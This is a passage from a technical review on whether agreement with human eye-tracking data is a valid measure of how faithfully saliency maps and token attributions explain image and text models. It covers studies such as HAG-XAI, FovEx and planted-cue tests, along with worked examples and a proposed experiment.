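Gaze studies on text often remove or merge features that people tend not to look at before calculating a score. Brandl and colleagues dropped the first and last token of each sentence because Transformers treat sentence borders unusually and the E-Z Reader predicts no fixations there. This is sensible for comparing reading models, but the last token is usually punctuation, so if a classifier relies on a final question mark or exclamation mark, the score doesn't include it.

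Merging scores has a subtler effect. Researchers must combine a language model's scores when the model splits a word into several tokens, or when a word and its attached punctuation form one unit in the eye-tracking data. Brandl and colleagues kept the largest score in each unit.

The earlier film review model shows what this can do. The exclamation mark contributed 0.60 and "superb" 0.30, and the exact explanation had a correlation of −0.59 with gaze. Now change the word order to "Acting tonight superb!" and count "superb!" as one unit, with the same gaze shares as before:

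| Unit | Share of gaze | Contribution, added up | Contribution, largest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| tonight | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| superb! | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| **Correlation with gaze** | | **0.59** | **0.63** |

The model still relies mainly on the exclamation mark, but this now raises the gaze score instead of lowering it, because the mark's weight is added to a word that people look at. If the mark had been attached to "tonight", which gets less gaze, the correlation would have been lower than −0.59. A high gaze score in a study that merges tokens is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores punctuation.

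Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, used the same reading data and tasks as Brandl and colleagues. They measured each token's importance by the size of the gradient of the correct answer, then added up the scores within each word. Even untrained networks with random parameters reached average correlations with gaze of up to 0.24 on film reviews. Adding up the scores probably contributed to this, because long and rare words tend to split into more tokens, which gives them larger totals, and readers also look at these words longer.

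The choice of layer and the way attention values are combined may also explain why studies disagree about how well attention matches human gaze. Wu and colleagues note that one group found large differences between Transformers and readers using maximum attention values from the last layer, while another found strong agreement after averaging first-layer attention over the parts of each word.

### Gaze agreement and accuracy

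Wu and colleagues found limited support for treating a high gaze score as a sign of a good model. Training a model on the reader's task raised the average correlation between its attributions and reading times in 12 of 14 cases, for example from 0.55 to 0.61 for the smaller version of BERT on film reviews. But most of the agreement existed before this training. The larger BERT and RoBERTa were more accurate than the smaller BERT but matched gaze less well, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.47 on film reviews. Wu and colleagues did not test faithfulness, so they compared models rather than the quality of explanations.

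The models' correlation with individual participants showed no clear relation to how accurately those participants did the task. For the smaller BERT, the correlation averaged 0.41 per person, compared with 0.61 for all readers combined. Averaging across readers removes individual habits, so a high correlation with the group may reflect how people read in general more than how anyone judged a particular review.

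Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, compared gaze similarity with accuracy across documents. Their 23 participants read 32 film plots and answered questions about them. The researchers measured the difference between the human distribution *H* and a model's attention *M* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

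$$D(H\,\|\,M)=\sum_x H(x)\log\frac{H(x)}{M(x)}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. A word without gaze adds nothing to this sum directly, but attention spent on it leaves less for the other words. If a share *s* of the model's attention falls on words without gaze, the divergence cannot be lower than −log(1 − *s*), which is 0.11 for a share of 10 per cent and 0.92 for 60 per cent.

For each plot, the researchers counted how many of nine models of the same type answered correctly, and compared the count with the divergence:

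| Type of model | Accuracy | Correlation between correct answers and divergence |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 |
| Convolutional | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet, a Transformer | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

The LSTM and convolutional models did better on plots where their attention was closer to the readers' gaze. XLNet was the most accurate, but its attention was significantly less humanlike than the LSTM's. Sood and colleagues conclude that researchers should not force every type of model to imitate human attention.

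The contrast in the last column is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose half of the plots because most of the LSTM and convolutional models failed on them, and the other half because most succeeded, which guaranteed a wide range of results for those two types. XLNet answered almost everything correctly, so its accuracy hardly varied and gaze similarity had little to predict. The study also used raw attention weights, which may not show what XLNet relied on. Its firmest result is that one model can be more accurate than another while having less humanlike attention, whether or not that attention explains its answers.

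## What happens when an explanation method is built to match human attention

Comparing existing explanation methods cannot isolate the effect of matching gaze, because the methods differ in many other ways. A more direct test is to adjust one method so that its maps match human gaze more closely, keep the model fixed, and check whether the maps become more or less faithful. Liu and colleagues did this for two image classifiers and two object detectors. Better gaze agreement usually made the maps slightly less faithful for the classifiers, while both gaze agreement and faithfulness mostly improved for the detectors.

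### A method with eight adjustable numbers

Their method, Human Attention-Guided XAI (HAG-XAI), uses two sets of numbers from a late layer of the network. The activations measure how strongly the layer responds to each of its learned patterns at each place in the picture. The gradients measure how much the output would change if an activation changed. Grad-CAM averages each pattern's gradient over the whole picture before multiplying it by the activations. HAG-XAI instead keeps a separate gradient for each place, as does FullGrad-CAM, a variant the researchers designed for object detectors.

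For a classifier, the map is

$$S=K_2*\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\left(K_1*\varphi_1(g_k)\right)\odot\varphi_2(A_k)\right)$$

where *A<sub>k</sub>* holds the activations of pattern *k* and *g<sub>k</sub>* the gradients. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two maps place by place, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. *K*₁ and *K*₂ are Gaussian kernels, which smooth a map (written ∗) by mixing each value with its neighbours. The functions φ₁ and φ₂ scale positive and negative values separately:

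$$\varphi(\theta)=a^{+}\max(\theta,0)+a^{-}\min(\theta,0)$$

If *a*⁺ is 1 and *a*⁻ is 0, the function discards negative values. If *a*⁻ is −1, it makes them positive. Each function has two parameters and each kernel has two more, its width and height, for a total of eight parameters.

Training chooses the eight numbers that minimize

$$\bigl(1-r(S,H)\bigr)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(S_i-H_i)^2$$

where *H* is the human map, *r* is Pearson's correlation and *n* is the number of pixels. Neither term measures how the model responds when pixels change, so training does not reward faithfulness.

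The method cannot copy the gaze map, because it applies the same eight parameters to every picture and always builds its map from the model's own activations and gradients. Several of the parameters only make the whole map brighter or darker. The order of the pixels, which is all that a deletion test uses, depends on four quantities: the widths of the two kernels, and the weight of negative values relative to positive ones in the gradients and in the activations.

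### Image classifiers

The classification test used 144 ImageNet photographs from 18 classes, such as lions, pizzas and umbrellas. Two networks, ResNet-50 and Xception, labelled 91 and 89 per cent of the photographs correctly. The human attention maps came from an earlier eye-tracking study with two tasks. In one, people named the object aloud as quickly as they could. In the other, they saw the label and typed an explanation of why it fitted, as if for a young child.

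Liu and colleagues first scored the human maps as if they were explanations of the networks. Maps from both tasks were less faithful than those from Grad-CAM and its refinement, Grad-CAM++. Human maps from the explanation task were more faithful than those from the naming task, perhaps because people look at just enough to name an object but look at more of its features when they have to explain the label. The researchers therefore predicted that fitting an explanation method to gaze would make it more plausible but not more faithful.

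In tests on photographs held back from training, HAG-XAI's explanations correlated more strongly with human gaze than those of existing methods in every case, and the correlation was above 0.7 for gaze from the explanation task. They were slightly less faithful to the model than those of existing methods in most cases. The exception was the insertion score for Xception, which was higher with HAG-XAI than with any other method.

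The treatment of negative gradients may account for some of the loss. Liu and colleagues found that negative gradients helped the maps match gaze, and training turned them into positive values in the detectors. Suppose two places in a photograph each have an activation of 1, with gradients of 0.6 and −0.5. The first place supports the predicted class and the second counts against it. A method that discards negative values marks them 0.6 and 0. With *a*⁻ at −1, the marks become 0.6 and 0.5. People may look at both places, so this can improve gaze agreement. But removing the second place would raise the score for the class, so a deletion test would penalize the new map. The researchers did not separately test how this setting affected the classifiers.

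### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around every object of certain kinds in a picture. Liu and colleagues trained two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, on 69,400 driving scenes. They recorded the gaze of 49 people who searched 160 other scenes for cars, trucks and buses, and of 27 people who did the same with a further 160. They used the first set to fit HAG-XAI and the second to test it. For detectors, the method makes a map for each detected object, divides each map by its total and adds the maps together. The division makes small vehicles count as much as large ones, which the method does because people searching a scene tend to pay more attention to small objects.

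Here the human maps did well as explanations, although the participants knew nothing about the detectors. The maps had higher insertion scores than the existing methods in most cases, and for YOLOv5s they also had higher deletion scores. Liu and colleagues measure deletion by how far the detector's confidence drops, so a higher score is better. On Faster R-CNN, FullGrad-CAM and FullGrad-CAM++, which discards negative gradients, beat the human maps on deletion. The researchers discount this result because those methods produce maps of scattered fragments, which can distort deletion scores.

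Fitting the maps to gaze raised their correlation with human maps to about 0.7 for both detectors, and HAG-XAI was more faithful than the existing methods on every measure except deletion for Faster R-CNN. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on YOLOv5s alone, reports that the fitted maps were also more faithful than the human maps. The method therefore kept information about the detector that gaze does not contain.

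The learned settings also worked, without any new gaze data, on a different collection of 5,000 everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. HAG-XAI improved modestly on Grad-CAM. The insertion score was 0.133 for HAG-XAI, 0.109 for Grad-CAM and 0.004 for FullGrad-CAM. The deletion scores, in the same order, were 0.756, 0.741 and 0.521.

### Shared features or repaired maps

Liu and colleagues infer that people and detectors use similar features, whereas people and classifiers differ. But existing explanations of detectors may simply have been poor, in which case smoothing could have repaired them whatever people looked at. The researchers' own tests with parts of the method removed help to separate these possibilities:

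| Parts of HAG-XAI in use | YOLOv5s: correlation with gaze | YOLOv5s: insertion | Faster R-CNN: correlation with gaze | Faster R-CNN: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.54 | 0.056 |
| Smoothing | 0.67 | 0.081 | 0.64 | 0.132 |
| Smoothing, equal weight per object | 0.69 | 0.082 | 0.72 | 0.131 |
| All, including φ₁ and φ₂ | 0.69 | 0.084 | 0.72 | 0.129 |

For YOLOv5s, smoothing alone produced 95 per cent of the improvement in insertion and nearly all of the improvement in deletion. For Faster R-CNN, it improved insertion slightly more than the whole method did. Giving objects equal weight raised the Faster R-CNN map's correlation with human gaze from 0.64 to 0.72 but did not make the map any more faithful.

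The smoothing corrected specific defects. In YOLOv5s, the gradients covered only small spots on each vehicle, and training produced a wide kernel for the gradients. In Faster R-CNN, a step that divides each region into a 7-by-7 grid had left a grid pattern in the map, and training produced a wide kernel for the final map. In the shorter paper, FullGrad-CAM beat the human maps on YOLOv5s when only a small part of the picture was deleted, apparently because it highlighted some of the most important pixels but missed the rest of the vehicle. The results on everyday photographs also fit this account, since Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over the whole picture, did much better there than FullGrad-CAM.

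So most of the gain in faithfulness probably came from repairing the maps. Gaze data did determine the width of the kernels, but Liu and colleagues did not try kernels of a standard width or kernels chosen for their insertion score, either of which might have worked just as well.

However, the repair could succeed only because the detectors depended on the places that smoothing filled in. This dependence is likely because a detector must locate each car and so needs evidence from the car itself, while a classifier can use anything in the picture that predicts the label. The faithfulness tests on detectors also removed or added no more pixels than the detected boxes covered in total, which favors any map with its highest values on the vehicles. A useful control would have been a smooth blob on each detected vehicle, drawn without gaze data. Since maps record only locations, the result does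 not show that people and detectors respond to the same features of a car.

If gaze agreement were a good guide to faithfulness for detectors, pictures with more humanlike maps should also have more faithful ones. Liu and colleagues checked this for the two FullGrad-CAM methods:

| Detector | Correlation of gaze agreement with insertion | Correlation of gaze agreement with deletion |
|---|---|---|
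| YOLOv5s | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.09 | −0.04 |

The insertion correlations are statistically significant but tiny. Even for the larger one, gaze agreement accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in faithfulness between pictures. The deletion correlations are indistinguishable from zero.

HAG-XAI's own results also show little connection between matching gaze and faithfulness. On YOLOv5s, its maps had a correlation of 0.69 with gaze whether or not another object partly hid a vehicle, but the insertion score, a measure of faithfulness, was 0.099 when a vehicle was partly hidden and 0.037 when it was not. In pictures with problems such as darkness or motion blur, the maps matched gaze better than in clear pictures (0.71 against 0.65), but faithfulness did not differ significantly.

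### Imitating the eye without gaze data

A method can also borrow from human vision without using any gaze data. People see sharply only the part of a scene that falls on the fovea. Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues (2025), in *FovEx*, apply this limit to the model. Their method blurs the picture and then looks for the places where a sharp spot would most help the model to recognize the class. If *x* is the picture, *x̄* the blurred copy and *G<sub>t</sub>* a mask that is bright around the current spot and, more faintly, around earlier ones, the model receives

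$$s_t=G_t\,x+(1-G_t)\,\bar{x}$$

The method then moves the spot's position *f<sub>t</sub>* a short way in the direction that lowers the model's loss *L* for that class:

$$f_{t+1}=f_t-\lambda\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_t}$$

with λ setting the length of the step. In the standard settings, it makes 20 such adjustments for each spot and finds ten spots. The explanation is the sum of ten equal Gaussian bumps at those positions.

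HAG-XAI learns from records of where people looked, but FovEx chooses locations by how the model responds to them. If grass helps a network recognize a cow, FovEx can mark the grass. Only the form of its maps comes from human vision. There was still some reason to expect the maps to resemble human gaze, because Schwinn (2022) had found in *Simulating Human Gaze with Neural Visual Attention* that networks with this kind of restricted vision produce humanlike sequences of fixations without being trained to.

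Panda and colleagues tested faithfulness on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and gaze agreement on 1,003 other photographs that people had viewed freely. They measured gaze agreement with the normalized scanpath similarity (NSS), which rescales a map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. The results for a vision transformer were:

| Method | NSS | Average Drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
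|---|---|---|---|---|
| FovEx | 0.72 | 14.0 | 0.84 | 0.240 |
| RISE | 0.63 | 15.7 | 0.78 | 0.158 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 0.62 | 29.8 | 0.67 | 0.200 |
| GAE | 0.41 | 86.2 | 0.81 | 0.172 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 40.1 | 0.82 | 0.157 |
| Class embedding projection | 0.12 | 34.9 | 0.82 | 0.155 |

Panda and colleagues conclude that explanations that agree more with gaze also do better on standard measures. Their table supports this only for some measures. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between NSS and faithfulness is 0.77 for Average Drop, −0.03 for insertion and −0.83 for deletion, where a positive value means that the more humanlike methods are more faithful. With only six methods, none of these correlations is statistically significant. As noted earlier, Average Drop can favour maps that leave most of the picture intact, and wider spots improved FovEx's Average Drop score while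 making its maps less precise.

FovEx also had the worst deletion score of the real methods on ResNet-50. It had the best on two other vision transformers, but its only real competitors there were Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The researchers attribute the weakness to FovEx's search, which looks for regions that are enough for the right answer when shown clearly to the model. These may differ from the regions the model needs for that answer. In a photograph of two goldfish, one fish may be enough for the label "goldfish", but deleting it leaves the other. The insertion test measures nearly the same thing that FovEx searches for, so a high insertion score is partly a result of the method's design.

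It is also unclear how much of FovEx's agreement with human gaze came from the form of its maps. Both FovEx's maps and human gaze maps consist of Gaussian bumps, and the comparison did not include a central blob or randomly placed bumps as baselines.

FovEx shows that a smooth, humanlike map doesn't require gaze data. In a test on 100 photographs, Panda and colleagues altered each picture according to its explanation map and reran an object detector. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new boxes overlapped the original ones by 0.83 with FovEx and by 0.09 with D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors. One small comparison with one other method is weak evidence, but it fits the view that explanations of detectors needed smoother maps more than they needed information about people.

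### When fitting to gaze costs faithfulness

The same adjustment can make one map more faithful and another less so. Suppose a picture has six patches in a row, and people give 30, 40 and 30 per cent of their gaze to patches 2, 3 and 4. A model's score is the sum of the patches' contributions. Smoothing replaces each patch's value in the map with half that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.

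In the first case, the model depends on patches 2, 3 and 4 in proportion to how much people look at them, but the explanation marks only patch 3. In the second, the model gets 0.8 of its score from patch 3 and 0.2 from patch 6, which nobody looks at, and the explanation shows exactly those shares.

| Map | Correlation with gaze | Average score during deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete map | 0.61 | 0.40 |
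| Incomplete map, smoothed | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Exact map | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Exact map, smoothed | 0.91 | 0.23 |

Smoothing raises gaze agreement in both cases. It makes the incomplete map more faithful by extending it to the rest of the object, but it makes the exact map less faithful because patches 2 and 4, which contribute nothing, now rank above patch 6.

Fitting an explanation to gaze therefore tends to help when the original map has faults that a human map lacks and the model relies on the regions people look at. It tends to do harm when the original map is already fairly accurate and the model relies partly on other regions. Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Fitting mostly raised faithfulness for the detectors, where the human maps were usually more faithful than the existing explanations, and mostly lowered it for the classifiers, where the human maps were less faithful.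 The study covered only two tasks and four networks, so it is moderate evidence for the rule. The researchers accept that features different from those people use may also contribute to a faithful explanation, and they plan to study them.

The possible loss also depends on how freely the method can change the map. Adjusting eight numbers shared by all pictures cannot erase one particular patch of background, which may be why the classifiers' explanations lost so little. The human saliency imitator described earlier, a full neural network, matched human maps closely without using the classifier. An explanation method with enough adjustable parameters could come close to the same result, even if it started from the model's own gradients.

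## How to test whether a gaze score is penalizing a correct explanation

*GLIMPSE* includes an example in which a vision-language model answered a question about a photograph correctly but got a negative gaze score. The attribution highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court, while people had looked at the players. The paper treats the court as equally good evidence, but one correct answer cannot establish that. There are at least four possible causes of such a mismatch:

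- The explanation is wrong, and the model relied on the players.
- The model relied on the court, and the court is a shortcut.
- The model relied on the court, and the court is a valid feature that people did not look at.
- The gaze record is a poor reference, for instance because the viewers had a different task.

Several of these can be true at once. Three tests help to separate them:

| Test | Result | Likely cause of the low score |
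|---|---|---|
| Change the highlighted input | The model's output stays the same | Wrong explanation |
| Try the cue on new data | The cue no longer predicts the answer | Shortcut |
| Compare gaze across people, tasks and measures | The results disagree | Poor gaze record |
| All three | The output changes, the cue still works and the gaze results agree | Valid non-human feature |

Checking whether the model uses a cue comes before checking whether the cue is valid, because validity is irrelevant if the model does not use the cue. The gaze record comes last because checking it may require new participants.

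### Testing the explanation without human data

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution must predict what happens when the input changes, and the model's training must have included inputs changed in the same way. Most deletion tests fail the second condition because they feed the model unnatural inputs. A swap can come closer to meeting it. For example, replacing an exclamation mark with a period produces the kind of review the model saw in training.

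Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid altered inputs altogether. If some highlighted words justify an answer, other texts with the same words should get the same answer. For a model *f* and a text *x*, they measure

$$m(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;x'\text{ contains the highlighted words}\bigr)$$

where *x*′ comes from the data on which people use the model. Suppose an explanation highlights only the exclamation mark, and the model labels 90 per cent of reviews with exclamation marks "positive". This is informative if the model labels half of all reviews "positive", but not if it labels 88 per cent of them that way. Exclamation marks also tend to occur alongside words such as "superb", so a swap is still necessary to show which of them the model uses. The measure also needs explanations that recur, and two photographs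 almost never have the same heat map.

Faithfulness tests can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An invented example is the review "Superb acting, never boring", which a model scores at 0.9 for "positive":

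| Explanation | Score without the word | Score with only the word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Superb" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The verdict depends most on "never", but "Superb" is enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a criterion based on what people will use the explanation for. Comprehensiveness is the natural choice for finding out whether a model depends on a cue that people skip, though it can miss a cue that another cue can replace.

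*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict in tests on two convolutional networks. Of five explanation methods, one called IIA did best on deletion and two other measures but always came third on CDROP, which is meant to measure how well a map separates one class from another. The researchers blame CDROP, partly because IIA's maps look focused. That reasoning relies on how plausible the maps look, and three of the four researchers had helped develop IIA.

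The metrics for written explanations may be even less reliable. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited language models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations. All the metrics they tested often failed to beat a random baseline. Attributions need different metrics, so this result may not apply to them. But no faithfulness metric is currently good enough to settle the question on its own, so a conclusion is safer when several tests support it.

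### Planted-cue tests

Researchers can also create a case where they know the right explanation. They insert a token into texts, or a patch into images, that determines the label, and train a model on this data. A faithful explanation of that model should highlight the inserted token or patch.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They used artificial tokens that did not occur in the original texts, and three kinds of cue:

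- **Single token:** one token means label 0, and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a further special token is present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

The researchers inserted the tokens into copies of real texts, set the labels to match the cue and added these copies to the original data, increasing its size by 20 per cent. They trained an LSTM and BERT on each mixture. On test texts that all contained the cue, these models were at least 99.7 per cent accurate. Models trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent, so nothing else in the texts predicted the labels.

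The score for an explanation method is its precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue. The researchers counted the top token for the single-token cue and the top two for the others. Gradient size is the length of the gradient for each token. LIME masks random words many times and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers. The results for short film reviews were:

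| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM: gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM: Gradient×Input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM: integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LSTM: LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT: gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT: Gradient×Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
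| BERT: LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The ranking of explanation methods changed with the cue. For the LSTM, integrated gradients came first on the token in context and third on the ordered pair, while Gradient×Input moved from third to first. The ranking also changed with the model: gradient size was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. On long reviews, Gradient×Input found the LSTM's single-token cue every time, but its precision on the token in context was only 0.35.

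Precision also depended on minor settings. For BERT's single-token cue, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.71 when they started from a mask token, as in the table, and 0.29 when they started from zeros.

The test is strong evidence about whether a method can find a decisive cue, but weaker evidence about natural cues, which usually compete with other information in the text. It also cannot show whether a method gives each token the right amount of credit, because the known answer only identifies which tokens matter, not how much each one does. The results come from a single training run per model. A researcher who suspects that BERT relies on exclamation marks should therefore plant a punctuation cue in similar texts and choose the method that finds it.

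### Testing the cue on new data

A planted token predicts the label perfectly within the experiment, but Bastings and colleagues call it a shortcut because they would not expect the rule to hold in slightly different data. For a natural cue, the researcher has to test whether the rule holds in other data.

New data are most useful when they separate the suspected cue from the features that people use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with a masculine word for "doctor". If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, nobody can tell whether a neuron responds to doctors or to men. Sentences about women doctors and about men in other jobs would show which it is. Similarly, testing the sports model requires photographs of players away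 from a court and of courts without players.

A model may not use a shortcut that exists in its data. Lee and colleagues discuss datasets in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often answer correctly when given only one of the two sentences, but later work found that models trained on both did not necessarily rely on this shortcut.

The researcher can then test whether using the cue helps. Suppose the film review classifier is 88 per cent accurate on reviews from another website. If replacing every exclamation mark with a period lowers its accuracy to 84 per cent, the cue is probably still valid there. If the replacement raises its accuracy to 90 per cent, relying on the cue does more harm than good.

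Faithfulness can also change with the data. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recognizer whose explanation can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. The explanation therefore needs retesting wherever the model is used.

Lee and colleagues argue that explanations can help evaluate models if researchers turn them into falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. For example, "The model looked at the court" is too vague to test, but an experiment could refute the claim that blurring the court lines will change the answer in at least half of new photographs.

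### Checking the gaze record

If people disagree about where to look, even an ideal map gets a low score. Suppose that each person's gaze map is a shared pattern plus independent individual differences, and that the maps of any two people have a correlation of ρ. A map that captures the shared pattern perfectly then has a correlation with the average of *n* people of

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

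When ρ is 0.25, about the level that Christian and colleagues found for photographs, the limit is 0.50 for one viewer, 0.79 for five and 0.93 for twenty. A score of 0.4 is therefore close to the limit if the reference comes from one viewer, but low if the reference comes from twenty. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the same simpler correction as Fel and colleagues, which divides the score by the agreement between people.

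Experts also differ in how they look at the same image. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists each read the same 41 chest X-rays, and the correlations between their gaze paths averaged 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically.

*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* shows how misleading an uncorrected score can be. On 91 chest X-rays, an outline of the lung area correlated at 0.637 with the radiologists' gaze, even though it contains no information about the model or any disease. One radiologist's gaze correlated at 0.632 with the others', and the best version of Grad-CAM reached 0.437.

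The researchers then subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays from its score. The outline's score fell to −0.187, while another radiologist's gaze scored 0.028 and the best Grad-CAM map scored 0.029. On the 17 X-rays without abnormalities, even another radiologist's gaze scored −0.056, so a low score on such images gives little reason to reject an explanation.

*How is Gaze Influenced by Image Transformations?* (2019) notes that recording conditions, including viewing distance, calibration error and image size, affect the results. In its set-up, a calibration error of one degree of visual angle was about 57 pixels, which could move a fixation off a small object. A researcher can shift the gaze map by the tracker's typical error and see how much the score changes.

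The choice of measure can also make an explanation map seem to disagree with human gaze. Stefani and colleagues found that maps from Vision Mamba, a recent type of image network, could overlap almost perfectly with human gaze on one measure but have almost no linear correlation with it.

Finally, the viewers may have answered a different question from the one the explanation addresses. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why dog?" and from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture may matter for telling a husky from a shih-tzu but not for telling a dog from a cat. So gaze from people who only had to say "dog" is a poor reference for a network that had to choose the breed.

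### A proposed experiment

Planted-cue tests have not settled how gaze scores treat valid features that people do not look at. Bastings and colleagues planted odd symbols that readers would probably notice, and they did not record gaze. *Investigating Human Factors in Image Forgery Detection* (2017) comes closer in one respect, because it counted how many fixations fell within the altered part of a picture. But it studied how people detect forgeries, not how well explanations describe models.

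The following experiment is a proposal, and there appears to be no published version of it:

1. Choose a cue that readers tend to skip. For example, write "this film" in 95 per cent of positive reviews and "the film" in 95 per cent of negative ones, and follow the same rule in new test reviews. This makes the cue valid within the experiment.
2. Train one classifier on these reviews and a control classifier on the same reviews with "this" and "the" assigned at random. Keep the test reviews in which swapping the two words reverses the first classifier's answer but not the control's.
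3. Record the gaze of people who judge whether these reviews are positive, and confirm that they spend little time on the cue. This requires a laboratory eye tracker, because webcams often cannot tell which short word a person is looking at.
4. Apply several explanation methods to both classifiers. Rank the methods by gaze agreement and by how reliably they highlight the planted word.

The control classifier helps separate the effect of the cue from the usual differences between methods, such as smoothness. If the objection is right, methods that find the cue should show the largest drop in gaze agreement from the control to the first classifier, and the gaze ranking should favour methods that miss it. If the two rankings largely agree, the penalty matters less than critics fear, at least for cues of this kind. A second group of readers could learn the rule beforehand. They would probably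 look at "this" and "the" more often, so the same explanation could get a higher score even though the model had not changed.

The experiment would not show how often ordinary models rely on such cues. That requires testing models trained on unaltered data.

### Baselines, smoothness and split scores

The easiest safeguard to add to an existing study is to report the score of a baseline that ignores the model, such as a central blob for photographs, a lung outline for chest X-rays, or word length or rarity for text. If an explanation method does not score higher than this baseline, its score is not evidence of agreement specific to the model.

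For text, it also helps to compare words that are the same part of speech. In the 2022 study by Brandl and colleagues, attention flow correlated at roughly 0.6 with reading times on film reviews, but the correlation was only 0.16 among nouns alone or verbs alone. Reading times probably vary less within one part of speech, which would account for some of the drop. But much of the overall agreement evidently came from differences between parts of speech, such as nouns and prepositions.

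Image maps should be equally smooth before researchers compare them. One way is to apply the same blur to every map and report the scores at several blur widths. The blurred map is a new explanation, so it needs its own faithfulness test. Huang and Chan's adjusted faithfulness test follows a similar principle for text.

Researchers can also report agreement separately for inputs that people looked at and those they did not. The earlier film review "Acting superb tonight !" is an example of where this helps. The exact explanation gives the exclamation mark a weight of 0.60, and the altered one leaves it out. A new, scrambled explanation keeps that weight but assigns 0.00, 0.10 and 0.30 to the three words.

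| Explanation | Correlation with gaze, all inputs | Share of weight on unfixated inputs | Correlation with gaze, fixated inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.59 | 60% | 0.76 |
| Altered | 0.74 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Scrambled | −0.99 | 60% | −0.94 |

The exact explanation's overall correlation is almost as low as the scrambled one's. The split scores show that the exact and altered explanations differ only in the weight they give the exclamation mark, and researchers can test this directly with a swap. Researchers using real gaze data have to choose a cut-off for "unfixated" and should report it.

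### Reporting plausibility and faithfulness separately

Wang and Wang argue that evaluations should consider both plausibility and faithfulness but keep them separate. A combined score can rank a less faithful explanation higher because it is more plausible. Suppose an accurate explanation scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for plausibility, while an altered one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their averages are 0.6 and 0.7, so the altered explanation ranks higher.

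Researchers also need to report how they produced the attribution, because choices such as the reference input can change the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for this. It cites a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because methods disagree this much, a gaze score for a single method is weak evidence about the model.

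The main objection to separate reporting is that an accurate explanation is useless if nobody understands it. Elisha and colleagues want evaluations to start from the questions users ask, and Dasgupta and colleagues accept that an explanation should make sense to people as well as reflect the model. This is a good reason to measure whether users understand an explanation, preferably by testing whether they can predict what the model will do. Gaze agreement is a poor substitute, because people can understand "the model relied on the exclamation mark" even if they never looked at the exclamation mark.

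American credit law combines the two requirements. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that lenders must send when they refuse someone a loan. These notices are meant partly to help applicants correct errors or improve their next application. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed grouping related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into reasons that an applicant can understand, and then calculating how much each group contributed to the refusal. This simplifies the explanation while still counting unfamiliar factors. Under the official guidance on credit scoring systems, lenders also cannot omit such a factor from the notice if it was a principal reason for the refusal.
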